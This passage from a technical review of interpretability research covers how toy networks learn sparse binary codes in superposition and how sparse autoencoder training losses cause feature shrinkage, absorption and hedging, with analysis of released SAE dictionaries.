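where a is the weight inside a codeword, b is the weight outside it, c sets the scale of the readout, and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse. With the trained network's codewords and the best a, b and c, the L4 loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. (Only two of the three numbers affect the output. Multiplying a and b by the same positive factor divides the pseudoinverse by that factor, so the change cancels.)

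The researchers then replaced the trained codewords with ones they had generated themselves. Some were random. Others were biregular, meaning that every codeword has the same length and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. They also tried reducing the overlaps. A program repeatedly picked two links between features and neurons, exchanged their neurons, and kept the change unless it increased the sum of squared overlaps. For codewords of five neurons, the results were:

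| Codewords | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Biregular | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Biregular, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |

Low, even overlap evidently matters more than which neurons each codeword uses, since a designed code can do as well as the learned one when both use the simplified weights. But no designed network beat the trained network itself, so the remaining 12 or 13% must come from details that the simplified weights leave out.

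Some of it comes from differences between the weights within codewords. Fitting every encoder weight separately, while keeping the pseudoinverse readout, lowers the ratio from 1.13 to 1.05. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, as one might expect if smaller weights reduce interference from these neurons. This pattern explains about two thirds of the variation in the weights, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the best weights vary almost as much in a biregular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

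The readout accounts for the rest. A freely trained readout lowers the ratio for the simplified encoder from 1.13 to 1.06. But a network whose readout had to be a scaled pseudoinverse throughout training reached 1.05, compared with 1.15 when the pseudoinverse was swapped in after training. Most of the increase in loss from the swap therefore arises because the original encoder had adapted to a slightly different readout. The pattern in the encoder weights and the small departures from the pseudoinverse are not yet fully explained.

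### How general is the result?

The researchers found the same solution when they restored the 1,000-dimensional random embedding but left out the residual connection. The codeword lengths, swap test results and three-number description were nearly identical. With an embedding of only 50 dimensions, the network treated its features less evenly, with a score of 0.20. A network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding scored 0.06. The researchers checked only the evenness of the errors in these last two networks and did not look for codewords.

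The task is also an easy case of computation in superposition, because all 100 functions are ReLUs, which each neuron already computes. Once a network stores features on small sets of neurons with positive weights, it needs almost nothing more to compute these functions. The construction by Hänni and colleagues handles a harder task, since it must combine different features in every possible pair. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the resemblance between their codewords and that construction suggestive, and leave open whether training finds similar codes for other functions or in networks with several layers.

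In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer ReLU network on a different task, identifying which of its inputs were active. The correct output for an active input was a fixed value, however large or small the input was. This network also learned binary codes over its neurons. The Bloom filter in the title stores a set by giving each item several positions in a list and marking them. An item counts as present if all of its positions are marked, so overlap between items occasionally causes a false positive.

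The unexplained properties are nearly the same too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe Gibson's network as having uneven weights within its codewords, a readout that departs from a scaled pseudoinverse, and a lower loss than designed alternatives. The similarity suggests that sparse binary codes can arise in tasks other than copying ReLU values. We can't tell how much the loss contributed, because the tasks differ. A task with fixed outputs may itself encourage a network to detect every feature instead of estimating half of them precisely.

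### A larger comparison of the two losses

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied mainly one size of network. Borobia and colleagues trained or generated 400 small networks on the same family of tasks, with 50 to 400 neurons each. Most had twice as many features as neurons. Some were trained with L4 loss and some with squared error, while others had untrained random codes or a fixed random encoder with a trained readout.

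For each encoder they calculated the cross-talk ratio, meaning the least possible cross-talk divided by the floor. They also calculated a recovery limit, which concerns on/off features. For a given feature, the limit determines how many features can be active before no weighted sum with a threshold can always tell whether that feature is on. A value of 4.49 means that this is possible for every feature with up to four active, but fails for at least one feature with five. The table gives the limit for the worst feature in each network, averaged over networks:

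| Neurons | Cross-talk ratio, squared error | Cross-talk ratio, L4 | Recovery limit, squared error | Recovery limit, L4 | Recovery limit, random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Features with almost no leverage dominate the total cross-talk, so a ratio of 18.6 or 32.3 doesn't mean that typical features in those networks have that much more interference. In an earlier set of networks with 100 features and 50 neurons, squared error produced leverages from 0.009 to 0.994, while L4 loss kept them between 0.480 and 0.519. A single feature with a leverage of 0.0092 contributes 1/0.0092 − 1, or about 108, to the total cross-talk, which is more than the floor of 100 for all 100 features together.

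These are the features that the network dropped. Training left them with short, nonzero vectors, which a readout has to amplify enormously to reach unit gain. The ratio would be infinite if the vectors were exactly zero, so its size depends mainly on how much of the dropped features happened to remain. A ratio of 18.6 would result if half of the features had leverages of about 0.026 and the other half had leverages close to 1.

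Short vectors also explain the low recovery limits. Suppose feature 2's vector points in the same direction as feature 1's but is a tenth as long. It then lies on the line segment between zero, which is the hidden vector for an empty input, and feature 1's vector. No weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries can be above a threshold for feature 2 and below it at both ends of that segment. In larger networks, a short vector can lie among the vectors of several other features in the same way.

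The networks' outputs are consistent with this. In the earlier set of networks, Borobia and colleagues counted an output above one half as a detected feature. With one feature active, the networks trained on squared error got every output right only 49% of the time, about the rate expected if they had dropped half the features. The L4 networks got every output right in all trials with three active features and in 84% of trials with four.

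### What training adds to a random code

The cross-talk ratio can't show that L4 loss produces a particularly good code, because random codes also come close to the floor. The recovery limit is more informative. At every width, L4 networks could handle one or two more active features than random codes.

This gain comes from training the encoder, since the limit by definition depends only on the encoder. With 100 neurons, the limit was 6.01 when Borobia and colleagues trained the whole network, 4.12 when they trained only the readout of a fixed random encoder, and 4.37 for an untrained code. On the fixed encoder, the trained readout had almost twice the least possible cross-talk, yet its task loss was 4.7 times lower than that of the pseudoinverse. When the encoder was trained too, the readout came within about 2% of the least possible cross-talk, and its task loss was 8.4 times lower than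 that of the pseudoinverse. Minimising cross-talk therefore conflicts with minimising the task loss on a random code, but training the whole network largely removes the conflict.

The difference between the losses also persisted when the data changed. With four times as many features as neurons, the recovery limit of the L4 networks fell from 6.02 to 4.31 at 100 neurons and from 8.04 to 5.62 at 200, while the limit for squared error stayed close to 1. When features were active twice as often during training, the L4 limit was almost unchanged at 50 neurons and slightly lower at 200.

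### Limits of the comparison

All 400 networks perform tasks from one family, and none has more than 400 neurons. The recovery limit is also a worst-case measure. It shows that no linear threshold can correctly recover the hardest feature for every combination of active features, but not how often the combinations that cause errors occur.

Borobia and colleagues trained the networks on values between −1 and 1 but tested their codes on features that were either 0 or 1. On the test inputs, the networks trained on squared error behaved almost linearly. The ReLU cut off only 4.6% of the values their neurons received, compared with 48.6% under L4 loss. But a network that gives each feature its own neuron needs the ReLU only when a feature is negative, and the test contained no negative features, so the result doesn't show that these networks failed to use their ReLUs in training.

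The effect of width is less certain than the effect of the loss. After measuring the three smaller widths, Borobia and colleagues predicted a recovery limit of 10.79 for L4 networks with 400 neurons, then trained those networks and measured 10.51. Random codes also improved with width, at a faster rate. The L4 networks' advantage grew from 1.33 active features at 50 neurons to 1.80 at 200, then fell to 1.60 at 400. Every network had 50,000 training steps, so the largest ones may have needed more. Training networks of one width for different lengths of time would test this.

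## How does a sparse autoencoder's training loss shape the features it learns?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't compare its output with the true feature values, as a toy model's loss does, so it compares the activations h with their reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z), \qquad z=\sigma(Uh+b), \qquad \hat h = Dz+c .$$

S is a penalty on active latents, λ sets its strength, and σ is a ReLU or one of its replacements. The feature values f and directions W don't appear in this formula.

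The reconstruction term alone barely constrains which features an SAE learns. For any network and any features, an SAE with 2m latents, arranged as opposite pairs along the m neuron axes, reconstructs every possible activation exactly, with up to m latents active at once. The sparsity term has to rule out solutions like this one, but the sparsest accurate description of h is often not the one that uses the true features.

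### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

The first SAEs for language models, from 2023, used an L1 penalty, $S(z)=\sum_j |z_j|$. Suppose one feature is active at value v, and one latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

$$(v-z)^2+\lambda z .$$

The loss's derivative is zero at z = v − λ/2, so the best latent outputs a value that is too low by λ/2, or 0 for any feature weaker than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with value 1 comes out as 0.8. The loss is 0.36 at 0.8 and 0.40 at the correct value of 1, so training pushes the output toward 0.8.

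Overlap between features changes the amount of shrinkage. If two features are strongly active together and their directions have inner product ρ, then by the same calculation each activation shrinks by λ/(2 + 2ρ). This is λ/3 when the directions are 60 degrees apart and λ when they are 120 degrees apart.

An L1 penalty also has to account for the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Designers either fix the decoder directions at length 1 or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

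### Selecting latents without shrinking them

Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values removes the shrinkage. In the one-feature example, a fixed penalty λ for being active makes the best value exactly v when v is above √λ, and 0 otherwise. But the count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers have found several ways to deal with this problem.

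A gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and others introduced in 2024, splits the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are on, and the other computes their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it doesn't shrink the values. The on/off step passes no gradient back, so the first part needs its own reconstruction loss.

A JumpReLU SAE, from the same year, gives each latent a threshold τ. The latent outputs its input unchanged above τ and 0 below it. To learn the thresholds, training substitutes an artificial slope for inputs in a narrow band around τ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use a version developed at Anthropic with the penalty

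$$S(z)=\sum_j \tanh\big(c\,|z_j|\,\|d_j\|\big),$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent j. This penalty rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so it approximates a count. At c = 4, the value they used on language models, a latent near 1 shrinks by only about 0.003λ, whereas under L1 it shrinks by 0.5λ.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. Instead, it keeps the K largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the L0 exactly, but the SAE must use K latents to reconstruct every input, however many features are present. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the bK largest activations across a batch of b inputs, so the SAE can use more latents on a complicated input than on a simple one. After training, it instead keeps the activations above a single fixed threshold. TopK-style and JumpReLU SAEs usually have an additional loss to revive dead latents, which have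 stopped activating and would otherwise get no gradient.

L1 SAEs now serve mostly as a baseline. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art and find that they perform almost equally well. Both still favour descriptions with few active latents, and this preference distorts features in a way unrelated to shrinkage.

### Absorption: when fewer latents give the same reconstruction

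Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has value 1 when active. The parent feature, "starts with S", is active on 25% of inputs. The child feature, "is the word *short*", is active on 5% of inputs, and only when the parent is active.

The readable solution gives each feature its own latent. The word "short" then activates two latents, and the L0 is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. In the alternative, latent 2 has the decoder direction $w_1+w_2$ and carries both features at once. Latent 1 keeps the decoder direction $w_1$, but its encoder subtracts the child:

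$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2), \qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2).$$

On "short", latent 1 no longer fires, and latent 2 reconstructs the whole activation. Latent 1 fires as before on every other word that starts with S. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the L0 falls to 0.25 in the second. The L1 penalty is also lower in the second solution, falling from 2 to √2 on "short" if decoder directions have length 1. Under TopK, another latent can take the place of latent 1 on "short", which lowers the reconstruction error.

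Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and reproduced it with these frequencies. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature depend on another, the SAE learned the solution above for that pair and still recovered the other two.

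The saving depends on the hierarchy, because if the child sometimes occurred without its parent, latent 2 would add a parent that wasn't there and make the reconstruction worse. An SAE with spare latents can make a similar saving on independent features that sometimes occur together. For example, a latent for "red triangle" can replace the two latents for "red" and "triangle" whenever both features are present.

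To look for absorption in a real model, they used the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They examined Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open model Gemma-2-2B. In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with the share of S words it activates on, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", where latent 1085 activates instead. Latent 1085 points only slightly along the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. It activates about five times as strongly, though, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

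They then checked whether the model uses this component. Switching off latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to spell "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. So the model relied on the first-letter information, and the SAE had moved it to a latent where nobody would look for it.

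Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of released ones and some they trained on two other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. It also can't cover the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first-letter information to another position in the text.

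Because of absorption, someone who uses latent 6510 to detect words that start with S will miss some of them and won't be able to tell from the loss. Absorption arguably isn't an error, though, since the code is exact and shorter than the readable one.

### Hedging: when there are too few latents

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that the squared error causes an SAE with too few latents to mix correlated features.

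The smallest case has one latent for two features. Suppose the latent turns on exactly when feature 1 does. An ideal latent would have the decoder direction $w_1$ and ignore feature 2. But squared error rewards guessing the average of whatever is missing, and feature 2 may have a different average when feature 1 is active. If the decoder bias c supplies the average for inputs without feature 1, the best decoder direction is

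$$w_1+\big[P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\,w_2 ,$$

where each P is the probability that feature 2 is active in that situation. The bracket is zero only if the features are independent. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs in four such settings, with feature 1 active on a quarter of inputs:

| Relation | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Predicted share of $w_2$ | Result of training |
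|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing in the latent |
| Child and parent | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive mixing |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive mixing, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative mixing |

For a parent and child, the ideal latent without a bias has an expected squared error of 0.05. The mixed decoder lowers this error to 0.04, and letting the encoder also respond to the child lowers it to about 0.038. In a tied SAE without biases, this best latent is the direction along which the data have the largest mean square, much as in principal component analysis. It contains 0.24 times as much of $w_2$ as of $w_1$, and the ratio in the trained SAE was about a quarter.

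A sparsity penalty can prevent only one of these kinds of mixing. When two features are positively correlated but can occur separately, a latent for one that mixes in the other also activates when the other occurs alone, which raises the penalty. Adding a negative component doesn't make a latent activate more often, and neither does mixing a child feature into its parent's latent, because the child never occurs without the parent.

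Absorption and hedging therefore respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Squared error |
| Data required | A child that always brings its parent | Any correlation |
| Latents | One for each feature | Too few for all features |
| Effect on the parent's latent | The encoder subtracts the child | Encoder and decoder both include some of the child |
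| Gets worse as the SAE gets | Wider | Narrower |

Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody knows which features are missing. Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training, alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should have moved along the new latents' directions. Absorption wouldn't cause this, because it changes only the parent latent's encoder. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

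In tests on Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. In one case, a single added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

### What happens when the L0 is wrong?

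An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it is allowed too few active latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on 50 features with perpendicular directions, so there was no superposition. On average, 11 features were active. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50, but at an L0 of 5 every latent became a mixture of features.

They then built an SAE from the true features and capped it at the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. SAE papers commonly compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the SAE built from the true features would look worse than the trained one.

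A smaller example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both features are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. If latent 1 points along $w_1$, it misses feature 2 whenever both are active, and the expected error is 0.4. If it points along $0.6w_1+0.4w_2$, rescaled to length 1, the error is 0.154. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso end their analysis there, but the SAE in their example has a second latent. With latent 1 along $w_1$ and latent 2 along $w_1+w_2$, the error is zero. This is absorption again, because feature 2 never occurs alone, and the tight cap on active latents makes absorption even more advantageous.

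They also prove a general result for tied TopK SAEs without biases. If some inputs have more than K active features, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the squared error. Suppose latent i is active and the cap shuts out latent j, although feature j is present. Tilting latent i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε, changes the expected loss at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j \mid A],$$

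where A is the event that this happens, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the two features' values. Since both values are positive, the tilt always lowers the loss.

The theorem only partly matches their experiments. With five features and an L0 of 1.8 instead of the correct 2, latents mixed in a positive amount of positively correlated features, a negative amount of negatively correlated ones, and nothing when there was no correlation. They explain the negative mixing with the same argument, but the formula above allows only positive mixing and doesn't require correlation. The decoder bias is a more likely explanation. Once a bias supplies each feature's average, latents reduce the loss only by tracking deviations from it, as in the single-latent case.

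Setting the L0 too high causes mistakes for a different reason. If two latents can always be active together, many pairs of directions in the plane of features 1 and 2 reconstruct both features equally well, so the loss no longer favors the true pair. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. Training also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

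The true L0 is unknown for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average overlap between decoder directions. Latents that share pieces of the same features should overlap more, and in the toy model the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using only a few latents for each, also peaked near that L0. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

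This result doesn't show that 200 is the right L0 in general. Some of the overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In the earlier work on absorption, the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma Scope came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Different latents may need different L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better at a high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalty strengths.

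### Nested losses

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and has to rebuild the activations several times, using only the first few latents, then more, and finally all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{M}\|h-\hat h_M\|^2 .$$

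Here $\hat h_M$ is the reconstruction from the first M latents, and the sum runs over a short list of sizes. (The full loss also includes the usual term for dead latents.)

The "starts with S" example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest group contains only latent 1. If latent 1 is silent on "short", the group reconstructs nothing on that input, which adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 to its expected error. If latent 1 stays active, only the child is missing, which adds 0.05. The nested loss therefore penalizes absorption, even though the full set of latents would reconstruct "short" perfectly either way.

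Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, nested in five sizes from 2,048 upwards. At an L0 of 40, they compared the result with a standard BatchTopK SAE:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | About 3 | About 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they were better at isolating single concepts, so switching off the latents for one concept did little damage to others.

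But the smallest group is itself a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In the example, the group's error falls further, from 0.05 to 0.04, if latent 1 adds a fifth of the child's direction to its decoder. Chanin and colleagues found the same problem and proposed multiplying each inner loss by a weight. Absorption gives the parent's encoder a negative component along the child's direction and hedging gives it a positive one, so the two should cancel at some weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave nearly perfect latents.

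On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the standard SAE and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. But two tests that should measure the same ability, removing one concept without disturbing others, gave the best results at different weights, and the researchers could not explain why. A single weight also can't balance every pair of parent and child features, because the right value depends on how often each occurs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs find the same features.

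### Would another measure of error help?

Replacing squared error with a different power of the error can't prevent absorption. The absorbing code reconstructs the activations exactly, so its reconstruction error is zero under any power, and its sparsity penalty is still lower than that of the code without absorption.

Hedging does depend on the power. Take the parent and child again, with the child present in 20% of the parent's appearances. If latent 1 adds a share a of the child's direction, the length of the error is a when the child is absent and 1 − a when it is present. The best a for each power, by direct calculation, is:

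| Loss | Share of the child in the parent's latent |
|---|---|
| Length of the error | 0 |
| Squared length | 0.20 |
| Fourth power of the length | 0.39 |

The fourth power, which helped toy networks represent all their features, makes this problem worse, because a latent spreads its error by including part of the missing feature. The plain length avoids the problem when the child is usually absent, because the best guess under it is the median, which is then 0. If the child is present in more than half of the cases, the median is 1, and the parent's latent includes the child completely. This calculation covers only one latent and two features, so a full dictionary trained on the plain length might have other problems.

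A more radical change is to ignore the activations and ask whether the model still behaves the same. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the reconstruction into the language model, let the later layers run, and compare the predictions for the next token. If p is the original distribution and $\hat p$ the new one, the loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

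$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat p(t)} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,e^\top F e, \qquad e=\hat h-h .$$

For small errors, the end-to-end loss is approximately a squared error weighted by the matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in each direction of activation space. These unequal weights are much like the importance weights in the toy models.

Ordinary squared error doesn't measure how the later layers use h. Training with it assigns latents to any direction with a large variance, even if the model never uses that direction, and may neglect a weak direction on which a prediction depends. The end-to-end loss doesn't penalize errors that leave the predictions unchanged. If the reconstruction is far from h, it may even lead to the same predictions through different computations in the later layers, and the latents would then describe a computation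 that the original model doesn't perform.

According to Braun and colleagues, end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance than standard ones while using fewer latents, both in total and on each input, and their latents are no harder to interpret. The Matryoshka experiments also show that higher reconstruction error doesn't always mean worse predictions from the model. Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs, but at higher L0 they preserved the model's predictions about equally well.

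End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because it runs the model's later layers. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) argues that a short finetune is enough. Its method trains with squared error for the first 95% of 500 million tokens, then adds the KL divergence for the last 25 million. Squared error stays in the loss during the finetune, which helps keep the SAE's output close to the original activations.

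An end-to-end loss doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either. When the absorbing code reconstructs h exactly, the later layers still receive h, so the KL divergence is zero.

### Tests on data with known features

When an SAE trained on a language model gives a poor result, the SAE may have failed or the model may not have the features in question. Synthetic activations separate these possibilities because the true features are known. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features with nearly perpendicular directions. About 34 features were active at once. Most features belonged to hierarchies, and there was some additional correlation between features. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored them in two ways. The first score is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, with each latent matched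 to a different feature. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest feature.

The best SAE design, a Matryoshka SAE, detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information for a weighted sum with a threshold to detect these features well, but SAE training failed to find the right weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because they had no labels and only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes hedging almost inevitable under squared error. The researchers chose this mismatch deliberately, because language models probably contain more features than any SAE has latents.

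Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite a low explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, every other design explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more and its latents got worse. A flexible encoder can apparently use chance overlaps between directions to rebuild an activation from the wrong latents. This may be one reason the simple one-step encoder has been hard to outperform.

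The ranking of designs was stable when the researchers varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. Stronger correlations raised the explained variance but slightly lowered the F1 score, as expected if latents mix correlated features. More variable feature values helped every SAE find the right directions but made weak activations harder to tell from interference. With these more variable values, the old L1 design matched the true directions best.

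*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more severe failure on denser data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct L0 explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

These data are very hard to decode. If all active features have value 1, the cross-talk on a tied readout of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. Even an encoder with the true feature directions and a threshold of one half would then wrongly activate about 400 latents on every input. A TopK SAE still recovered the directions almost perfectly in one of the two versions of the data. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising because they differ only in whether the cap applies to each input or to a whole batch.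 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also expected their findings about BatchTopK to carry over to TopK.

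## What does the geometry of trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries show?

Anyone can measure the decoder directions of a released SAE, even though nobody has a list of the language model's true features to compare with the SAE's latents. These directions form a code with more directions than dimensions, like the codes in the toy models. Borobia and colleagues calculated the leverage of every direction in such codes and compared each code's least possible cross-talk with the floor for a code with the same number of latents, n, and the same number of dimensions.

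They did this for 40 matrices. Of these, 24 are SAE decoders: 11 for Qwen models, three for Pythia-160m and ten for SmolLM2-135M. The other 16 come from LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution and attention, and contain the directions along which its MLP neurons write their outputs. (The paper's introduction calls all 40 matrices sparse autoencoders, but the detailed results confirm the split into 24 and 16.)

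All 40 had more cross-talk than a random code of the same shape. Their ratios to the floor ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, compared with 1.0000 to 1.0005 for the random codes. The SAE decoders gave these results:

| SAE decoders | Latents per dimension | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (11) | 16 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Pythia-160m (3) | 5.3 to 85.3 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 |
| SmolLM2-135M (10) | 64 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |

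The excess is consistent but small. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more squared cross-talk, so cross-talk is typically only about 10% larger. No released matrix has a ratio close to those of the toy networks trained on squared error, which averaged between 18.6 and 32.3 because the networks had almost dropped half of their features.

The ratio depended more on the layer than on the dictionary's width. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at layer 30. In each Qwen model, the ratio was highest in a middle layer and lowest in the deepest layer measured. SmolLM2-135M also had its highest ratio in a middle layer, but its lowest was near the start, at layer 3. For Pythia, a sixteenfold increase in the number of latents left the ratio near 1.07, although the leverages became much more uneven. The ratio depends mainly on the latents with the least leverage, so it hardly changes when the leverages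 of the other latents spread out.

These measurements use only the decoder matrix, with every direction scaled to length 1. They therefore include dead latents, which still affect the leverages of the other latents, so two SAEs that compute the same function can get different ratios.

### When a linear readout must fail

Borobia and colleagues also used leverage to find a number of active latents at which a linear readout with a threshold is certain to fail on some input. A direction with leverage h is a weighted sum of the other directions, with squared weights that add up to h/(1 − h). If h is small, the weights are small too, and some average of inputs without the latent produces the same hidden vector as an average of inputs with it. A threshold on a weighted sum can't separate two groups of inputs whose averages coincide. For h up to 1/2, failure is certain once the number of active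 latents k reaches

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)\,h}{1-h}} .$$

For the 40 released matrices, the latent with the least leverage reached this point at 13 to 45 active latents, 4 to 40 fewer than for the matching random codes.

The formula Borobia and colleagues use gives a number at which failure is certain, but the first failure can come much earlier. For a random code with 800 features in 400 dimensions, the formula gives roughly 26, while the recovery limit they calculated directly was 8.91. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a random code is still safe where a released dictionary has already failed. Their comparison shows only that every released matrix has at least one direction with unusually low leverage.

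Several of the Qwen SAEs have 32,768 latents in 2,048 dimensions. A perfectly even code of this shape is certain to fail on some combination of latents once 48 are active, and these SAEs use 50. But such combinations may never occur in real text, so this limit is a poor guide to normal use.

### A control with an untrained model

Training an SAE might produce uneven leverage regardless of the data. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of SAEs released by EleutherAI. One set was trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights. Both sets used the same training recipe, text and ten layers.

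The SAEs for the random model had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and the SAE for the trained model had a higher ratio in every layer. A random code of this shape has a ratio of 1.0001, so fitting an SAE produces at most a small part of the excess. The rest depends on something the model learned, at least for this one pair of models.

This doesn't show that the decoder directions are the model's own features, because training also changes the overall distribution of activations. For instance, it may concentrate their variance in a few dimensions, and that alone could make the leverages uneven. Suppose we draw 32,768 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, stretch the space until 20 dimensions account for nearly all of their length, and then scale each direction back to length 1. The ratio is then about 1.12 by direct calculation, although none of the directions represents anything. A better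 control would be an SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the trained model's activations.

### Does good reconstruction identify the directions?

Under ideal conditions, it does. Finding a set of directions from data that combine only a few of them at a time is called dictionary learning, and the data determine the directions if:

1. every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most k of n directions, with nothing left over;
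2. any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, so no activation has two such descriptions;
3. every combination of k directions occurs, with many different values;
4. the learned dictionary also has n directions, uses at most k at a time and reconstructs every activation exactly.

The learned directions are then the true ones, apart from their order and scale. The case k = 2 shows why. Activations that combine directions 1 and 2 fill one plane, and those that combine directions 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line along direction 1.

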